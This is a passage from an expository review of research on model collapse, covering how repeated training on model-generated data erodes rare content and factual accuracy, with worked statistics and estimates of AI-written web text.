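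The third error is imperfect training. Gradient descent may find a poor solution even with unlimited data and a network that could represent the distribution perfectly. The three errors can also interact. For example, a more flexible network may represent the true distribution better, but it can also fit the random variation in a particular sample more closely.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

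The effect of finite samples is easiest to see in a loop without the other two errors. Draw n values from a bell curve with variance σ², and calculate their mean and variance. Then draw n new values from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, describe each generation exactly:

new mean = current mean + a random step with variance (current variance)/n

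new variance = current variance × a random factor that averages 1

Nothing pulls the mean back toward its original value, so the steps add up. Averaged over many runs of the loop, the variance stays at σ², so the expected squared drift of the mean after T generations is T × σ²/n. With n = 100 and T = 100, this is σ², which corresponds to a drift of one standard deviation.

The spread of the curve usually shrinks, even though the variance doesn't change on average. A quantity that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of its starting value, and repeatedly multiplying by the random factor has a similar effect. With n = 100, the median standard deviation is about 60% of the original after 100 generations and under 1% after 1,000. About a quarter of runs are wider than the original after 100 generations, and runs like these keep the average variance from falling.

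Rare values become much rarer as the curve narrows. In the original curve, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation shrinks to 60% of its original size, those values lie more than five of the new standard deviations from the mean, and fewer than one draw in a million will produce one.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in this loop goes to zero, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Suresh and colleagues found that the mean in each run settles at some value, because its steps get smaller as the curve narrows. Both results can be true because the expected distance is an average over all runs, and a few runs that stay wide can drift very far. The number of generations before the spread falls below a given level grows roughly in proportion to the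 sample size, n.

### How rare words disappear

For an example a little closer to language, suppose a model learns only how often each word occurs and then samples a new corpus of the same size. A word missing from one corpus gets a probability of zero, so it never returns. This table shows the approximate chance that a word has disappeared, calculated with the formula of Suresh and colleagues.

| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
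|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 14% |

Common words survive for a long time, but more than a third of the words that occur only once disappear in the first generation. A real network would lose them more gradually, because it gives some probability even to words it has rarely or never seen.

The same loop eventually reduces a 70/30 split between answers A and B to a single answer if each generation samples its answers and trains only on those of the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues show that each answer's chance of surviving equals its original probability, so A survives in 70% of runs and B in 30%, regardless of which is true. With 1,000 answers per generation, reaching a single answer takes about 1,200 generations on average, whereas greedy decoding removes B in one.

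Shumailov and colleagues also tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate continuations of passages from that text, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28, or by about half a bit per token. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. The researchers used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so some of the narrowing may come from the decoding method.

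### Replacing old data or keeping it

All of these loops except the run that kept 10% of the original data follow the replace regime. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the replace regime with the accumulate regime, which keeps all earlier data.

The mean of the bell curve shows why this matters. To keep the calculation simple, hold the variance at σ². Before generation i, the current estimate m is the average of all i − 1 earlier batches. The new batch comes from a curve centered on m, so its average is m plus a sampling error eᵢ. The average of all i batches is then

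((i − 1) × m + m + eᵢ) / i = m + eᵢ/i

The new batch therefore moves the estimate by only 1/i of its sampling error. Under replacement, it would move the estimate by the whole error. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and each has an expected square of σ²/n:

expected squared error when data accumulate = (σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/i²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same result for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship and then generates noisy new data from it. With d inputs, N examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the first model's error is σ²d/(N − d − 1). The table shows later generations' error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, each generation still discards all earlier data, but the latest model generates enough new data to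 match the size of the accumulated dataset.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.635 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.645 |

A larger dataset slows the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if the earlier data are kept. This is true even though the original data make up just 1/i of the training set in generation i, a share that shrinks toward zero.

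Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression, when datasets are large. The bound means that, no matter how many generations pass, the estimate is at least as accurate as one based on about 61% of the original data alone. Synthetic data therefore do limited harm in this setting, but a developer who could identify them would do better to leave them out.

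The proof assumes that the model is of the right kind for the data, so it covers errors from finite samples but not errors from a model that is too simple. It also assumes that each generation trains on all the data accumulated so far. Dey and Donoho simulated a version that needs less compute, in which each generation trains on a fixed-size random sample of that data. After 100 generations, the error seemed to be leveling off above the bound for training on all the data, but they couldn't tell whether it would keep rising slowly.

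Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both regimes by pretraining small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data were therefore synthetic. The table shows the loss on held-out stories.

| Model | Sampling temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
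| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

With accumulation, loss fell slightly instead of rising. The theory doesn't predict this improvement, but it may have occurred because later generations had larger datasets and so trained for more steps. Replacing the data with an equally large synthetic dataset still raised the 9M model's loss to 2.18 by the fourth generation. Decoding matters a lot under replacement. A temperature of 0.3 turns a 70/30 split into about 94/6, so rarer continuations disappear much faster than they would through sampling error alone.

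Accumulation worked less well in an experiment with an image model trained on faces. The model's loss still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the faces it generated stopped including details such as glasses. A distribution can evidently lose some of its less common features without a large increase in average loss.

### When synthetic data limit the gain from more data

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding more data can stop improving a model when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic.

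Their result is also easiest to see with an average. Suppose that a share p of the data comes from a source whose mean is wrong by c. The average of all the data is then wrong by p × c, however much data there is. In linear regression with many more examples than inputs, Dohmatob and colleagues find

test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is now the total number of examples and c² measures the mismatch between the synthetic and real data. More data shrink the first term but not the second. If c² is 1, a synthetic share of 10% leaves an error of at least 0.01, and a share of 1% leaves at least 0.0001. The claim about 1% is therefore correct, but the limit may be too low to notice until the rest of the error is very small.

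This is consistent with the π²/6 bound because the two results make different assumptions about the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data whose distribution differs from the real one as synthetic, and the limit appears when that mismatch stays constant as the dataset grows. In the accumulate regime, the synthetic data are wrong only because of sampling error, which shrinks as the original dataset grows. Which result applies to real language models depends on how much of their error is a lasting bias, and that can't be determined from either theorem.

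Giving synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues show that, as data become plentiful, the best weight for mismatched data approaches zero, effectively discarding them. A developer would have to know which data are synthetic to reduce their weight or discard them. The result also concerns data that nobody has selected for quality, and filtering with a verifier could change the mismatch.

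Training on model output can harm larger models more than smaller ones. In a simplified neural network, Dohmatob and colleagues found that when the synthetic data are poor, increasing the network's size worsens the damage until the network is large enough to fit every training example. Increasing it further can reduce the damage but not eliminate it. They also trained GPT-2 models with 12, 18 and 24 layers entirely on synthetic stories. The deeper models had lower loss with fewer than 10 billion training tokens, but the shallower ones did better beyond about 30 billion.

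In another test, the researchers mixed synthetic and original stories in varying proportions. The larger the share of synthetic stories, the more slowly the loss fell as training data increased. The researchers expect the loss to level off eventually or to fall only very slowly, but this experiment shows only the slowdown.

### Eight definitions of collapse

These papers disagree partly over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. Several of these researchers had also worked on the accumulate experiments, so they were not neutral. In the table, "loss" means average loss on real data.

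| Definition | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in loss | Loss rises quickly and severely, though papers often don't define how severely |
| Any rise in loss | Loss is higher than after training on real data alone |
| Unlimited rise in loss | Loss keeps growing over the generations without any bound |
| Shrinking variance | Output becomes less diverse until it is almost always the same |
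| Changed scaling law | Additional data no longer improve the model at the expected rate |
| Lost or merged modes | The model misses whole groups of real cases or blurs them together |
| Lost tails | Rare real cases disappear |
| New unreal output | The model produces data that the real distribution doesn't contain |

An error that rises to 1.645 times its original level and stops there counts as collapse under the second definition but not under the third. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a dispute over such a result. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on an accumulating mixture of real and synthetic faces, and its error doubled by the fifth generation, then leveled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

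Definitions can also change within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues describe early collapse as the loss of tails, but their theorem about the bell curve is about expected distance from the original distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the tails disappear. In an earlier version of the study, perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues see no collapse there under the definitions based on loss that grows without limit, lost modes or lost tails. The result qualifies as collapse only because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced.

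### How realistic is full replacement?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that full replacement poorly describes how developers pretrain large models. Old text stays on the internet after developers train a model, people add new text, and the major developers already have collections from before synthetic text became common. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and filtering has improved. The share of real data is probably falling, but Schaeffer and colleagues are unsure whether it will approach zero.

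They also estimate how long a complete collapse would take. In the loop that samples words, the expected number of generations before only one word remains is proportional to the dataset's size times the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the beginning of total collapse. This is a good argument against the most extreme prediction, but it has little bearing on rare cases, which disappear much sooner. The calculation also assumes a perfect learner and unaltered sampling, and the results at temperature 0.3 suggest that ordinary decoding choices can make collapse much faster.

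Their forecast reflects this difference. They don't expect loss to rise catastrophically or without limit in models pretrained on accumulating data. They do expect some rare cases and groups of cases to disappear, though they can't say how many or how quickly, and they think scaling laws may change. They acknowledge that readers might dispute their assumptions about how developers train models, or prefer to be more cautious.

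*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes models with 56 million to 13 billion parameters that trained entirely on synthetic text, with no directly copied human text. Other language models wrote the roughly 80 billion tokens of training text, basing it mainly on passages in 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs.

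The writing models worked from human text and the experiment covered only one generation, so it differs from the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied. The researchers still saw a form of narrowing when they prompted a single large model for questions, because it used only a limited range of phrasings and formats. They therefore trained a separate model for the task and chose the type, difficulty and style of each question at random with preset probabilities. *It's All Training* claims that varied tasks and source passages reduce the risk of collapse, but doesn't test this over repeated generations.

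### A continuing supply of real data

Most of the theory from 2024 starts with one real dataset and adds only synthetic data. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a case closer to the web, in which fresh real and synthetic data arrive in every generation and developers keep all of it without knowing which is which. If α is the share of real data in each new batch, they prove that after t generations the distance from the true distribution is at most proportional to

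t^(−min(p, α))

apart from a logarithmic factor when p = α. Here p describes how quickly the same kind of model would improve on uncontaminated data. Suppose p is 0.5. If at least half of each new batch is real, apart from that boundary case, contamination doesn't slow the guaranteed rate of improvement, and the bound halves each time the number of generations quadruples. If only 10% is real, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many generations. The model still approaches the true distribution in theory, but that may be little comfort to anyone waiting for it. The formula is an upper bound, so actual progress could be faster.

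This result is compatible with *Strong Model Collapse*, even though the synthetic share never goes to zero. The synthetic data improve along with the models that generate them, so their mismatch with the real data shrinks. The proof assumes the model can learn any distribution in the relevant class at the rate p, which excludes a permanent bias. Wang and colleagues also show that if the real data are always biased in the same way, the models converge on the biased distribution. Correcting the bias in later real data can let them recover.

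The guarantee also depends on keeping old data. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, examine a loop without accumulation for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Each generation trains on a share α of fresh real data, with the rest coming from the current model. When the errors in each generation are small, an error from m generations ago contributes to the current divergence with a weight proportional to

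(1 − α)^(2m)

With 10% fresh data, an error's weight falls by half in a little over three generations. With 50%, it falls by three quarters in one generation. If every generation adds an error of the same size, the total levels off at about 5.3 times that error with 10% fresh data, 1.3 times with 50%, and 1.01 times with 90%, up to constants that the theory doesn't determine. Fresh data therefore limit the buildup, but the divergence can't disappear while each generation adds new errors.

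Khelifa and colleagues tested this on data with several clusters. After 20 generations, the clusters had spread out badly with 10% fresh data and moderately with 50%, but were stable with 90%. The bell curve usually narrows under replacement, so repeated training on model output can make a distribution too narrow or too wide, depending on which errors dominate.

These results make it hard to name one safe share of synthetic data. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) suggest different shares for different tasks, with 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. The order is sensible, but the numbers are rules of thumb that don't follow from the theorems, in which the effect of a given share also depends on the mismatch, the supply of fresh data and whether developers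 keep the old data. The confusion over definitions also continues in this review, which describes *Strong Model Collapse* as being about outputs that become almost deterministic, although that paper's main theorem is about test error that stops falling as data increase.

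## What happens to factual accuracy over several generations

Perplexity doesn't measure how many of a model's own statements are false, but sample outputs from the OPT-125m experiment of Shumailov and colleagues show how far the text drifted. Given a passage about the masons who built medieval parish churches, the first model continued with other churches and dated one to both the 18th and the late 19th century. The generation 5 model continued with a list of languages, and the generation 9 model with black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits.

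The researchers suspected that repetition might explain the decline, but when they penalized repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original. They didn't measure whether the models' output was true. The example of the church with two dates shows only that the first model made factual errors before any synthetic training, and the jackrabbit example shows that later models stopped writing about the subject altogether.

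### Fluent answers that become wrong

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested factual accuracy directly. They retrained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that had already been post-trained, for 15 generations on excerpts from Wikipedia. Each training set had 8,000 blocks of 64 tokens, and the previous generation's model had written 25%, 50% or 100% of them. Each generation trained for only half an epoch (half a pass through the data) so that changes would be gradual. The researchers then asked the models 500 multiple-choice questions, 100 each on global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history.

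The researchers call this decline knowledge collapse and describe it in three stages. At first the model's answers stay accurate. Then it starts to give wrong answers, but in the right format and with high confidence. Finally it breaks down, producing incoherent text and scoring 28% or less on accuracy, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When 25% of the training text was synthetic, the model began to give fluent wrong answers only in the later generations. At 50% this began about midway, and at 100% it began within the first few generations and the model then broke down.

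Keisha and colleagues don't give exact generations for these changes, but they follow individual questions. One is about what the kshatriyas and the shramanas, two groups in ancient India, both opposed. The right answer is Brahminic orthodoxy. The table shows each model's answer and the probability the model gave it.

| Generation | 25% synthetic | 50% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
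| 0 | Bhakti devotionals (77%) | Bhakti devotionals (77%) | Bhakti devotionals (77%) |
| 1 | Brahminic orthodoxy (94%) | Brahminic orthodoxy (95%) | Brahminic orthodoxy (82%) |
| 2 | Brahminic orthodoxy (97%) | Brahminic orthodoxy (95%) | Legalistic asceticism (81%) |
| 4 | Brahminic orthodoxy (over 99%) | Brahminic orthodoxy (88%) | Unrelated fragment (56%) |
| 6 | Brahminic orthodoxy (99%) | Legalistic asceticism (90%) | Unrelated fragment (9%) |
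| 11 | Bhakti devotionals (86%) | Legalistic asceticism (98%) | Gibberish (0.1%) |

The original model got this question wrong, and one round of training corrected it, so individual answers can change in either direction. A second example, about Spain's motives in the Americas, follows the same pattern, but its three columns start with different answers at generation 0, without explanation, although all three runs began with the same model.

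The paper also defines α inconsistently, as the share of synthetic text in the main text and one part of the appendix, but as the share of real text in another part of the appendix. The main text's definition is almost certainly correct, because under the other one, the run labeled 100% synthetic would have used only real text, yet it broke down fastest. The 50% run is the same under both definitions.

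A more serious limitation is that the experiment has no run trained only on real text. Repeated fine-tuning on Wikipedia excerpts might by itself make an assistant model worse at answering questions. Most of the excerpts also had little to do with the questions, so the model may have forgotten facts without being trained on false versions of them.

The experiment with subject-matched text fits this explanation. Keisha and colleagues selected Wikipedia passages about religion, repeated the training, and tested the model on the 100 questions about world religions. Accuracy fell by 0.00054 per generation, compared with 0.00837 for general text. Over 15 generations, that is a loss of about one correct answer instead of 13. The benefit didn't carry over to other subjects. The description of the religious corpus is puzzling because the researchers kept 100 passages of about 64 tokens but report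 8,000 training blocks of that length.

Models may retain some of the facts they get wrong in these tests. On US history with 50% synthetic text, accuracy collapsed by generation 6 with prompts that included solved examples, but only around generation 8 with short-answer prompts. If a model still answers correctly with one type of prompt, it hasn't lost the fact. The numbers for this comparison need checking, because the appendix gives an average accuracy of 72% for short-answer prompts, while the axis on the graph of the same experiment ends near 35%. The study also covers only one small model and five subjects.

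### Medical models, with a control group

In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) ran the comparison that Keisha and colleagues left out. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on answers to 5,000 biomedical questions, each with a source text. In the recursive runs, each model's answers became the training data for the next. In the control runs, every generation trained on the original human answers. The table shows the change between the first model and the fourth, averaged over two runs. The score for disease names runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer leaves out diseases in the human answer or adds others.

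| Measure | 0.5B, model answers | 0.5B, human answers | 3B, model answers | 3B, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on disease names | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Diseases and chemicals that appear in the source text | −16 points | +5 points | −24 points | +9 points |
| Answer length | +6 words | +4 words | +18 words | −5 words |

Repeated fine-tuning therefore doesn't explain most of the decline. The larger model's answers grew longer while fewer of the diseases and chemicals in them came from the source text. It may have invented more, but the measure also counts correct synonyms as mismatches, and Bhandari and Lingthep make no claim about hallucination rates. One pair of models, with two runs of each, is too little evidence to show that larger models generally decline more.

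Leaving out a fact can be as harmful as inventing one. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a system based on Llama 2 to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Each generation saw the same images but learned from the previous generation's reports. By generation 4, the share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality had risen from 13.3% to 40.3%. Almost all the added harm came from omissions, since the system's ability to detect critical findings fell from 80% to 8% while its rate of invented findings stayed near 20%.

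He and colleagues found the same loss of rare findings in text-only models. After four generations, a sample of radiology reports from a GPT-2 model mentioned no masses, nodules or fractures. Qwen3-8B, trained on notes about glaucoma patients, used more than three times as many different words as before, but its use of terms that distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. A developer who measured only vocabulary size would have seen an improvement. Every generation started from the original pretrained model, so the damage must have passed through the generated text.

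Two physicians edited each generation's discharge summaries for 25 patients until they were fit for use. They changed 57% of the text from the first model, which had learned from real summaries, and about 88% of the text from the last two. The 57% figure suggests that the first model was already not very good. The X-ray results for collapsed lungs also contradict each other. In one analysis, detection fell from 82% to 30%, but in another, the system reported the condition in 95% of all images, up from 34%. The evidence that omissions increase over generations is stronger than the evidence for any one of these percentages.

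### Why the speed of decline varies

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that reusing the random numbers used to sample text can make this kind of training fail much faster. If a user sets one seed for a batch, the popular program vLLM gives every prompt in the batch the same random numbers. Reusing that seed in each generation favors the same words at the same positions again, and training makes those words still more likely. With StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When the researchers changed the seed in every generation, the share was still 0.95, and with a separate seed for each prompt it stayed above 0.99.

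This fault explains the rapid loss of variety in their runs but not all of the damage, because three of the eight models still became incoherent with separate seeds. Keisha and colleagues also fixed their random seeds, but the same fault probably doesn't explain their results. They appear to have used a different software library, which draws separate random numbers for each text in a batch.

Fresh human text slows the decline. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Gemma models in stages. At each stage they added new human text and had the latest model rewrite all the earlier text, so the share of human text fell from 100% to about a sixth. They couldn't reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages. They measured factual accuracy by checking whether a model gave a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one.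 Models kept more facts on this test when training ignored tokens that the model already gave a probability above 0.9, because such tokens are more common in model-written text than in human text.

Wang and colleagues, whose theorem covers training with a continuing supply of real data, saw a similar effect in a 125-million-parameter GPT model. The model's output lost nearly all its variety when it trained only on synthetic text, but a modest share of real text kept the model stable.

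Repeated training on synthetic data can improve a model. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B trained on synthetic data from a method called KITE and improved on every benchmark for nine generations, with smaller gains toward the end. The benchmarks mostly test reasoning, so these gains don't show that the model kept its rare facts. When Llama 3 8B instead trained repeatedly on its own high-temperature text, its perplexity on Wikipedia rose with each generation.

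### Several models that share their text

Text on the web comes from many models, which might correct each other or spread each other's mistakes. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, the copies wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again.

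A single model did best at first because it trained on all the real text rather than a share of it. But its perplexity rose quickly, and the group of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds. For a model almost three times as large, the best group size was 16. Each model in a larger group also trained on less synthetic text per round, which could account for some of the benefit, although further tests suggested that the amount of data doesn't explain all of it. The experiment measured perplexity, so it doesn't show whether the models corrected false claims.

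Sharing text can also make different models more alike. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral for one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. In each round, each model read a random half of a shared pool of posts, answered, and added its answer to the pool. The pool started with 20 human posts expressing varied opinions. After 60 rounds, when 90% of the posts came from models, the three gave nearly identical answers. The researchers didn't retrain the models, and a forecast about Bitcoin has no known right answer. Still, agreement among models would be weak evidence of truth if they had all read the same pool.

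### When errors build up and when they level off

None of these experiments measured the share of false claims in each new training set. A simple model shows how that share could change. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

Let e be the share of false claims in the current training data, e₀ the share in fresh human text, and a the share of the next training set that is synthetic. Each model turns a share h of the true claims into false ones, for instance because some facts were too rare in its training data to learn. The model or an outside check corrects a share c of the false claims.

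A synthetic claim can be false because it was already false and nothing corrected it, or because it was true and the model corrupted it. Adding the errors from fresh text gives

e(next) = (1 − a)e₀ + a[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h]

The share stops changing when e(next) equals e, which happens at

e = [(1 − a)e₀ + ah] / [1 − a(1 − c − h)]

The table starts with human text in which 2% of claims are false, and assumes that each model corrupts 5% of true claims.

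| Synthetic share (a) | False claims corrected (c) | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 4.5% | 6.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 0% | 6.4% | 18.5% | 26.1% | 32% |
| 100% | 0% | 6.9% | 24.2% | 41.3% | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 5.9% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

With neither fresh text nor correction, errors build up until every claim is false. Either one is enough to make the share of false claims level off, but that share can still be high. With 10% fresh text and no correction, almost a third of the claims end up false, even though each model corrupts only one true claim in twenty.

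The share in the first few generations is a poor guide to where it will settle. After one generation, the runs with 50% and 100% synthetic text differ by less than three points. Each generation multiplies the distance to the final value by a(1 − c − h), which is 0.475 for the 50% run but 0.95 for the 100% run without correction. An experiment that stops after three or four generations could easily miss most of the eventual difference.

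In this example, better models help about as much as better checking. With 90% synthetic text and no correction, reducing h from 5% to 1% lowers the final share of false claims from 32% to 10%. With h still at 5%, a developer would have to correct about 88% of the false claims in every generation to bring the final share down to 5%. This calculation assumes that earlier human text is replaced each generation. Keeping it would also slow the increase.

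### What the average error rate leaves out

The calculation uses one corruption rate for all facts, although models corrupt rare facts far more often than common ones. Suppose that 90% of claims are common and models corrupt 1% of them, while the other 10% are rare and models corrupt 41%. The average corruption rate is still 5%. With half of the data synthetic and no correction, about 3% of the common claims end up false, compared with about 30% of the rare ones. The overall share of false claims is 5.7%, slightly lower than the 6.7% in the table, so a developer watching only that share would see nothing unusual.

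Rare facts can also disappear without anyone stating a false version. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured a related effect, the loss of rare words, in simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The models were trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and Le counted every word outside the 1,000 most common as rare. After 12 generations of only synthetic text, the training data contained 20% of the rare words in the first training set. The share was 49% when each generation included 10% fresh text, and 86% when each included 50%. A calculation based only on the chance of missing a word when sampling came within three percentage points of every result.

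For OPT-125m, the same calculation predicted that sampling alone would leave 33% of the rare words in the training data after ten generations without fresh text, but 59% remained. Each generation started from the original pretrained parameters, which probably restored some of the lost words. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102, a much larger increase than Shumailov and colleagues found, perhaps because Le's models wrote their text from scratch instead of continuing passages by people. With 10% fresh text, perplexity leveled off at 68.

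The calculation also doesn't account for consistent falsehoods, because it gives every false claim the same chance of correction. Krestnikov's models discounted only scattered errors, so c could be close to zero for a misconception that several models share, even if most isolated mistakes disappear. The overall error rate might then level off while that misconception kept spreading.

The rate of corruption, h, may also change. In the breakdown Keisha and colleagues observed, the model could no longer answer at all, so it would have corrupted far more than it did at the start. A rising h would raise the final error rate as the loop continued. But if developers improve their models between generations, h may fall, and the share of false claims could decline even as more of the data becomes synthetic.

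Finally, a claim can become false because the world changes. Le describes this with a formula for the share of facts that a series of models holds correctly:

q = φ / [1 − (1 − φ)s(1 − u)]

Here φ is the share of facts that fresh text supplies in each generation, s is the chance that a model copies a fact correctly, and u is the chance that the fact has changed since the last generation. If fresh text supplies 15% of the facts and copying is perfect, all the facts are eventually correct when none change, but only 78% are correct when 5% change in each generation.

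Le tested factual accuracy over several generations of models in an invented world of 2,000 facts. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models became and the more often they gave outdated answers. Models that continued from the previous generation's parameters, instead of starting from scratch, kept more knowledge when the facts stayed the same but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

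## AI-written errors on the web and in later training data

In the simple model of how errors build up, the result depended heavily on the share of synthetic text in each new training set. Developers rarely publish that share, but most pretraining text comes from the web, and researchers have measured how much text on the web is now AI-written.

### How much of the web AI writes

The largest measurement is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. It estimates that 24% of the archive's pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and found 10%.

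Other studies counted different things. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published sites in the Internet Archive, and *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites made up mostly of AI text. The marketing agency Graphite counted news articles, blog posts and lists, and Axios reported the results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

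| Study | Sample | Detector's known errors | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | Flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022; missed over a quarter of AI text in English and almost two thirds in other languages | 24% of pages in August 2026, after correction |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, January 2021 to July 2026 | Flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT | 10% of pages in July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
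| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025 | None in small tests on texts of more than 50 words | About 35% of new sites by mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites, 2020 to July 2026 | Flagged 0.12% of human-written sites; missed every test site from five of nine 2026 models | 20.9% of sites from 2026 are mostly AI text |
| Graphite, in Axios | 55,400 English articles and lists, January 2020 to March 2026 | Axios gives no rates for the three detectors | About half of new articles since early 2025 are mostly AI text |

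Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between new pages and all pages. Old pages stay online, so AI's share of the whole web is well below its share of recent text. Pew Research Center's two figures show this within one sample, although Pew says only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those may not be typical. Graphite's plateau is also compatible with continued growth, because if AI writes half of all new articles every year, its share of all articles keeps rising toward half. That doesn't explain why Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before 2025 to 8.1 since. They also counted pages that people wrote and AI edited, and pages that aren't articles.

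The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain. For pages only in English the estimate of Visokay and colleagues is even higher, 32.8%, although both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, on crawls a month apart. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes. A simplified version of their correction is

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

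In English benchmarks, the detector caught about 72.5% of AI-written text and had a false positive rate of 4.5%. If it flags 27% of pages, the true share is about 33%. Applying the same detection rate to Pew's 10%, with a false positive rate of 1%, gives about 13%. The remaining gap probably comes from how the teams selected pages, extracted the text and set the detector's threshold. For instance, Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

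Their stated margin of error, from 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. They added a second detector, Binoculars, as an independent check, but it did barely better than chance on real web pages. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram, and there is no set of labeled web pages for measuring how much AI text Open Pangram now misses.

Newer models can make detection harder. He and Govindan also used the detector Binoculars, combining its scores for 15 pages per site. This worked very well on text from older models but missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The share of sites in their data detected as mostly AI-written peaked at 25.0% in early 2025 and then fell. They suspect that the detector started missing sites, not that people built fewer of them. A commercial detector still caught all the new sites they tried it on, but it cost more than 300 times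 as much.

### Pages that people and chatbots reach

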